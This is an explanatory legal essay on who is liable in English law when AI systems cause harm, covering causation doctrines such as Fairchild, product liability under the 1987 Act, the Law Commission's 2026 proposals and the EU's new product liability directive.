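In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), workers had developed mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, after several employers negligently exposed them to asbestos. Medical experts could not tell which exposure had caused the disease. The House of Lords held that each worker only had to prove that an employer's breach had materially increased the risk of the disease. This goes further than the test of material contribution to damage, which requires the claimant to prove that the defendant's breach played a part in the injury. Under *Fairchild*, a defendant may be liable even if its breach played no part.

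The exception applies only if each defendant was in breach, the breach increased the risk of the injury that happened, and it is scientifically impossible to prove whose breach caused it. Courts also expect the competing causes to have worked in the same or a similar way. In *Wilsher v Essex* (1988), a hospital negligently gave a premature baby too much oxygen, which was one of five possible causes of his blindness. The House of Lords refused to treat the extra risk as sufficient proof of causation.

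Mandagere reports the UKJT's suggestion that the "black box" nature of AI might lead a court towards the *Fairchild* exception. A&O Shearman points out that courts have not used it outside personal injury, but the patient's claim is for personal injury. A bigger obstacle is that the cause of an AI error is often expensive rather than impossible to investigate. If an expert can correct the data and run the same scan again, proof is possible and the exception is no longer justified. Flawed labels and a software bug may also be too different in kind for the exception to apply, as the possible causes were in *Wilsher*.

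The patient might not recover in full even if the exception applied. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the House of Lords held that under *Fairchild* each defendant pays only for its share of the risk. Parliament reversed this for mesothelioma, but not for other injuries. If all three companies had been careless and created 40, 35 and 25 per cent of the risk, a patient with losses of £100,000 could recover £40,000, £35,000 and £25,000 from them. If the data firm were insolvent and uninsured, the patient could not recover its £25,000 share.

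### Liability that falls on the wrong party

Some critics worry more about who ends up liable than about harm for which nobody is liable. The Law Commission cites Lawton and colleagues' 2024 article, *Clinicians Risk Becoming 'Liability Sinks' for Artificial Intelligence*. A liability sink is someone who bears liability for a system's mistakes despite having little control over how it works. The doctor who approves the system's diagnosis is an obvious candidate because he or she is easy to identify and certain to owe the patient a duty.

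Requiring a doctor to check an AI system's result does not necessarily make it more accurate. The Commission reports that Agarwal and colleagues (2023) found that an AI system working alone diagnosed 92 per cent of chest X-ray cases correctly, compared with 74 per cent for radiologists alone and 72 per cent for radiologists using AI. If those figures held for other tests, a hospital that added a human check could give patients somebody to sue without improving their diagnoses. An NHS trust would normally pay the damages for a doctor it employs, so the doctor is more likely to face a disciplinary investigation or harm to their career than to have to pay.

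The Joint Committee on Human Rights made a similar complaint in its report of 14 September 2026, concluding that large developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems, which often have fewer resources and are worse placed to identify risks. The Committee wanted responsibility to rest with those best able to prevent harm, and called for an AI Bill and a new regulator. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*, reports that the Committee's recommendations would place due diligence duties on developers as well as deployers.

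The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026) lists inadequate liability and redress among ten critical gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety. Among other approaches, it suggests a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. The government had two months to answer the Joint Committee, and by the usual timetable its reply to the second report is due in January 2027.

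These complaints do not establish a liability gap in the Law Commission's sense. If a hospital has to pay for a developer's mistake, the patient is compensated and the dispute is about fairness between the two organisations. But shifting liability can hurt future patients, because a developer that never pays has less reason to fix its model. It can also hurt the injured patient if liability falls on a small company that lacks the money or insurance to pay the claim.

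Parliament has already taken a different approach to self-driving vehicles. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must compensate the injured person without proof that anyone was careless. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was legally responsible, such as the manufacturer. The injured person does not have to work out which company in the supply chain was at fault, and if none was, the insurer bears the loss. The rule depends on compulsory motor insurance and covers only vehicles that the government has recognised as able to drive themselves. There is no general requirement to insure AI systems, so the patient with the missed tumour has no equivalent insurer to claim against.

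## Opacity, proof and strict product liability

The patient with the missed tumour must prove that a company's carelessness caused the error, and the companies hold most of the evidence. Opacity makes proof harder, whether a company keeps its methods secret or its own engineers cannot explain the output.

### Evidence that a company keeps secret

The Law Commission illustrates secrecy with *State v Loomis*, in which the offender argued that the use of his COMPAS risk score violated his right to an individual sentence based on accurate information. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the argument, partly because the score came from public data and his own answers and partly because the sentence did not depend on it alone. The Law Commission also quotes Justice Abrahamson, who noted that people routinely asked the developers how COMPAS worked but "few answers were available".

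That was an American criminal case, and a claimant in an English civil court has a better chance of seeing the evidence. The parties generally have to disclose documents that damage their own case or help the other side, even confidential ones. A judge can protect trade secrets by letting only the lawyers and experts read them. If a party withholds or destroys evidence, the judge may infer that it was unfavourable.

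Disclosure could decide the case of the household robot that injures an infant. If the makers' records showed that engineers had left crawling infants out of the training images to save money, the family could rely on a specific act of carelessness, and an expert could test whether the omission contributed to the injury. Without the records, the family might not know what to allege. Documents are harder to get from a foundation model developer that is based abroad and is not a party to the claim, because the family may need help from a foreign court.

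### Outputs that nobody can explain

Disclosure does not help the claimant if the developer does not understand how the system works either. The Law Commission quotes Anthropic's statement about large language models that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

To establish factual causation, the family must compare what happened with what would have happened if the makers had been careful. If the makers allegedly chose the training data carelessly, the comparison is with a model that nobody has trained. An expert could try to train it, but for a large foundation model the cost might be far greater than the damages. Training also involves chance, so two models trained on the same data can behave differently in a rare situation.

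Even when an expert could answer the question, the claimant may be unable to pay for one. The Law Commission expects expert evidence on AI to be expensive, and warns that trade secrets may keep the expert from seeing the necessary data. Claimants can share costs by suing together, but Crown Office Chambers' *How will the Law Commission's consumer class actions project alter the litigation landscape* (2026) describes group claims over products as too expensive, complex and slow. These claims often depend on whether an outside funder expects to profit. The think tank IPPR argues in *Empowering people to hold tech accountable* that English procedure itself gives companies an advantage over the people they harm.

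### Whether AI is harder to explain than people

The Law Commission cites Zerilli and colleagues (2019) for the objection that demanding transparency from AI involves a double standard. Factual causation depends on what the defendant did, and the reasons behind the accident are often irrelevant. If a sensor would have stopped the robot whenever a small child was within reach, the family does not need to know why the robot moved towards the child. The objection is therefore strong where the missing precaution works independently of the model, but weaker where the alleged mistake lies in the training.

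AI is easier to investigate than a person in one respect. An expert can give a diagnostic system the same scan repeatedly, change one detail and record the effect, whereas a radiologist who knows that the patient had a tumour cannot read the scan afresh. But the expert needs a record of the system's inputs and the version that was running at the time of the accident. If an adaptive system has since changed and nobody kept a copy, the expert cannot run this test.

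The UKJT says in the Legal Statement that these difficulties are no worse than in other fields. Older cases give this view some support. In *Scott v London and St Katherine Docks* (1865), bags of sugar fell on a man outside a warehouse. The court held that an accident can itself be evidence of carelessness if the defendant controlled the thing that caused it and such accidents do not normally happen when people take proper care. In *Carroll v Fearon* (1998), a badly made tyre failed on a motorway, and the Court of Appeal did not require the victims to identify which worker had made the mistake.

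These cases would help the family less than they helped the victims of the sugar and the tyre. Judges know from experience that bags do not fall out of well-run warehouses, but they have no such experience of household robots. The makers could also rebut the inference of negligence with records of their careful testing, which the Law Commission's example assumes they have.

Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's outputs from its internal workings, could reduce the problem. An expert might find a pattern of activity in the model that normally accompanies rubbish, show that it appeared when the robot's camera captured the infant, and check whether suppressing the pattern made the robot stop. This would explain the accident but would not show that careful developers would have prevented it. The expert would also have to persuade the judge that the method was sound, since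 the Supreme Court held in *Kennedy v Cordia* (2016) that expert evidence must rest on a reliable body of knowledge. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights still described AI systems as a "black box" whose results have no clear explanation.

### What the 1987 Act requires

Under strict liability, the family would not have to prove carelessness. The discussion paper covers the 1987 Act in little more than a paragraph and an endnote, although it mentions that the Commission was about to start a separate project on product liability.

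Under the 1987 Act, a claimant can sue the manufacturer, a business that puts its own brand on the product, or the company that imported it into the United Kingdom. A shop is liable only if it fails to identify the producer, or whoever supplied the shop, when the claimant asks. The Act covers death, personal injury and damage to private property worth more than £275. It does not cover damage to the product itself, damage to business property, or pure economic loss, which is financial loss that does not result from an injury or damaged property.

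A product is defective if it is not as safe as "persons generally are entitled to expect". The court considers all the circumstances, including the product's marketing, warnings, likely uses and time of supply. A producer has a defence, often called the state-of-the-art defence, if scientific and technical knowledge at that time was not advanced enough for a producer of similar products to discover the defect.

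*A v National Blood Authority* (2001) shows how far liability can extend beyond fault. Patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions, some before any screening test was available. The judge held that the infected blood was defective and that the state-of-the-art defence failed, because the risk of infection was known even though nobody could tell which bags were infected. The robot's makers also knew that a moving machine might hurt a child, so a clean test record would not necessarily give them the defence.

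The family would still have to prove a defect. In *Gee v DePuy* (2018), 312 claimants sued over metal hip implants that had shed debris into their bodies. They lost because all artificial hips wear, and they had not proved that these implants were less safe than the public was entitled to expect. A robot maker could similarly argue that its machine injures fewer infants than older robots or human cleaners do. Most people would probably expect a household robot never to attack a baby, but a court might find it harder to decide how often a diagnostic system may miss a tumour.

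Mindy Duffourc of Maastricht University argues that the idea of a defect is hard to apply to AI products because lawyers developed it for products with fixed characteristics, not products that behave (abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog, *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior*, 2026). The law judges people's behaviour by standards such as reasonable care, but it has no equivalent standard for the behaviour of products.

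Questions similar to those about fault can also return when courts decide whether a product is defective, because they may consider whether a safer design was available and whether the product complied with regulations. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers (APIL) complains that judges give too much weight to regulatory approval. For example, a CE mark on a lower-risk medical device shows only that the manufacturer believes the device complies.

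Opacity matters less under the 1987 Act than in negligence, because the claimant does not have to explain exactly what went wrong. In *Ide v ATB Sales* (2008), a mountain bike's handlebar broke and the rider was injured. The Court of Appeal upheld his claim although he had not proved how the defect arose. The family in the robot example could win in the same way.

Claimants still have to prove that the product caused the harm. In *Hufford v Samsung* (2014), a householder lost because he could not prove that a fire had started in his fridge-freezer. The family can easily show that the robot struck the child, but the patient with the tumour would have to prove that a correct result would have led to earlier treatment and a better outcome.

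### The same model as a robot and as a download

If the family bought a complete robot, the model inside it is part of a product and the 1987 Act applies. If they instead bought a plain robot from one company and downloaded the same model from another, the robot company would argue that its hardware was safe and followed the software's instructions, while the software company would argue that it had not supplied a product. The Law Commission doubts, in an endnote, that the Act covers software, and therefore thinks it unlikely that the producer of a software-only AI system could be liable.

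If neither company had been careless, the child's injury would be compensated in one case but not the other, although the model, the accident and the child were identical. Supplying the software on a memory stick might even change the outcome. In *St Albans v ICL* (1996), a Court of Appeal judge suggested that a disk containing a program counts as goods, while the program alone does not. His remark was not binding, however, and concerned contracts of sale.

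Updates raise the same problem. If a robot is safe when sold and a faulty update makes it dangerous a year later, the makers can argue that the robot was not defective when supplied and that the update is not a product. They can make a similar argument if the robot became dangerous by learning in the customer's home. The family could answer that a robot that could learn to hurt people was defective from the start.

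### What the 2026 consultation would change

The Law Commission now provisionally proposes to remove the distinction between physical and digital supply. Most of its other proposals would widen the range of defendants or the types of damage covered, or give claimants more time to sue.

| Provisional proposal | Gap it would close | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Treat software and AI systems as products, however a company supplies them | The downloaded robot model and the diagnostic tool would come within the Act | A claimant would still need a defect and a kind of damage that the Act covers |
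| Clarify liability when someone substantially modifies a product | Uncertainty about who is responsible after fine-tuning or retraining | Disputes about which changes are substantial |
| Make online marketplaces, fulfilment providers (which store and send goods for sellers) and UK authorised representatives potentially liable | Cases in which the producer is abroad or impossible to trace | A foreign developer that supplies users directly and has no representative in the UK |
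| Compensate for destroyed or corrupted data | An AI agent deletes a family's photographs | A leak that leaves the original data intact |
| Extend the ten-year limit to 25 years for latent harm | An injury that appears only after the present right to sue has expired | Lost records and models that no longer run |

The Commission also proposes a new framework for psychiatric harm and compensation for property used both privately and professionally. Chambers and Partners' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) supports a 25-year limit, because the current limit can end a claim before the injured person could have known that a product was to blame.

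The most important proposals for opaque systems concern proof. The Commission proposes a rebuttable presumption of defect in cases of exceptional evidential difficulty, meaning that the court would assume a defect unless the producer disproved it. Opacity would then disadvantage the producer, which may struggle to show that a model it cannot explain was safe. But the presumption would not cover whether the defect caused the injury. The patient could rely on it to help show that the diagnostic system was unsafe, but would still have to prove that earlier treatment would have worked.

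The Commission proposes a risk-sharing mechanism for the same difficult cases. If damages were proportional to the probability of causation, a claimant with losses of £100,000 and a 40 per cent chance that the product caused them would receive £40,000, instead of nothing under the ordinary rule. Producers would sometimes pay for harm they had not caused, and claimants with stronger cases might object if the mechanism reduced their damages. Its fairness would depend on how exceptional the difficulty of proof must be before it applies.

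The Commission would keep the existing defences and update them for digital products. This leaves open the liability gap closest to its original concern, where a careful developer sells a system with a defect that nobody could have discovered. If the state-of-the-art defence succeeds, the injured person cannot recover from the producer in negligence or under the 1987 Act. *A v National Blood Authority* suggests that the defence is narrow, but it could more plausibly apply to a wholly new kind of AI failure than to the known virus in that case.

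Strict liability may also not cover harm during testing. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, notes that recent incidents with AI agents have raised the question of who is responsible before a system reaches the market. The 1987 Act gives a defence to a producer that never supplied the product to anyone, so people harmed by an agent a company was still testing would normally have to prove negligence.

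The changes would also not help most people who lose only money. The investors who relied on an AI system's false statements, for example, suffered no injury and lost no data.

SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms* explains that the UKJT's draft dealt with economic harm through professional negligence, negligent misstatement and defamation, and applied the 1987 Act only to physical harm. The government may go further on financial losses from cyber breaches. According to Martin (2026), in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*, the government promised in its October 2026 budget to consult in 2027 on who should be liable for such breaches, building on the Law Commission's review.

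### The European Union's approach

The European Union has already replaced the 1985 directive on which the 1987 Act is based. Directive 2024/2853 covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. Manufacturers remain responsible for defects that arise from updates they control, so the argument about a faulty update would fail. CMS's *Product Liability reform* notes that Northern Ireland is due to adopt the directive by the same date, so a company selling one AI product across the United Kingdom could face two regimes.

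The directive also goes further on evidence. A court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the defendant refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction during normal use caused the damage, which seems to describe the robot. Henderson Chambers' *Proposed defective products directive* (2022) described the original proposal as reversing the burden of proof in technically complex cases. Under the final text, the claimant must still show that a defect or a causal link is likely, but the court can presume both defect and causation.

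Like the Law Commission's proposals, the directive does not cover pure economic loss. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make evidence easier to obtain and causation easier to prove in fault-based claims, but announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. Jahangir interviews Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left and the case for trying again.

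### Support for reform

The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) notes that the Commission's reports on other subjects had already identified the need for a product liability project. According to Osborne Clarke, the Commission's 2021 consultation on its programme of work and separate consultations by the Office for Product Safety and Standards also indicated support for reforming the 1987 Act. Supporters of reform may still want different changes. Acting on APIL's complaint about regulatory approval, for example, would make it easier for claimants to win, while a manufacturer would prefer approval to count for more. Insurers can price strict liability more easily if the law defines it clearly, but a presumption of defect could increase the number of successful claims.

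Freshfields welcomes the Commission's commitment to consider innovation and the adoption of new technology during the review. These factors are likely to matter most for the state-of-the-art defence. Developers can argue that they should not have to pay for defects nobody could have found, and injured people can reply that they had even less chance of finding the defects.
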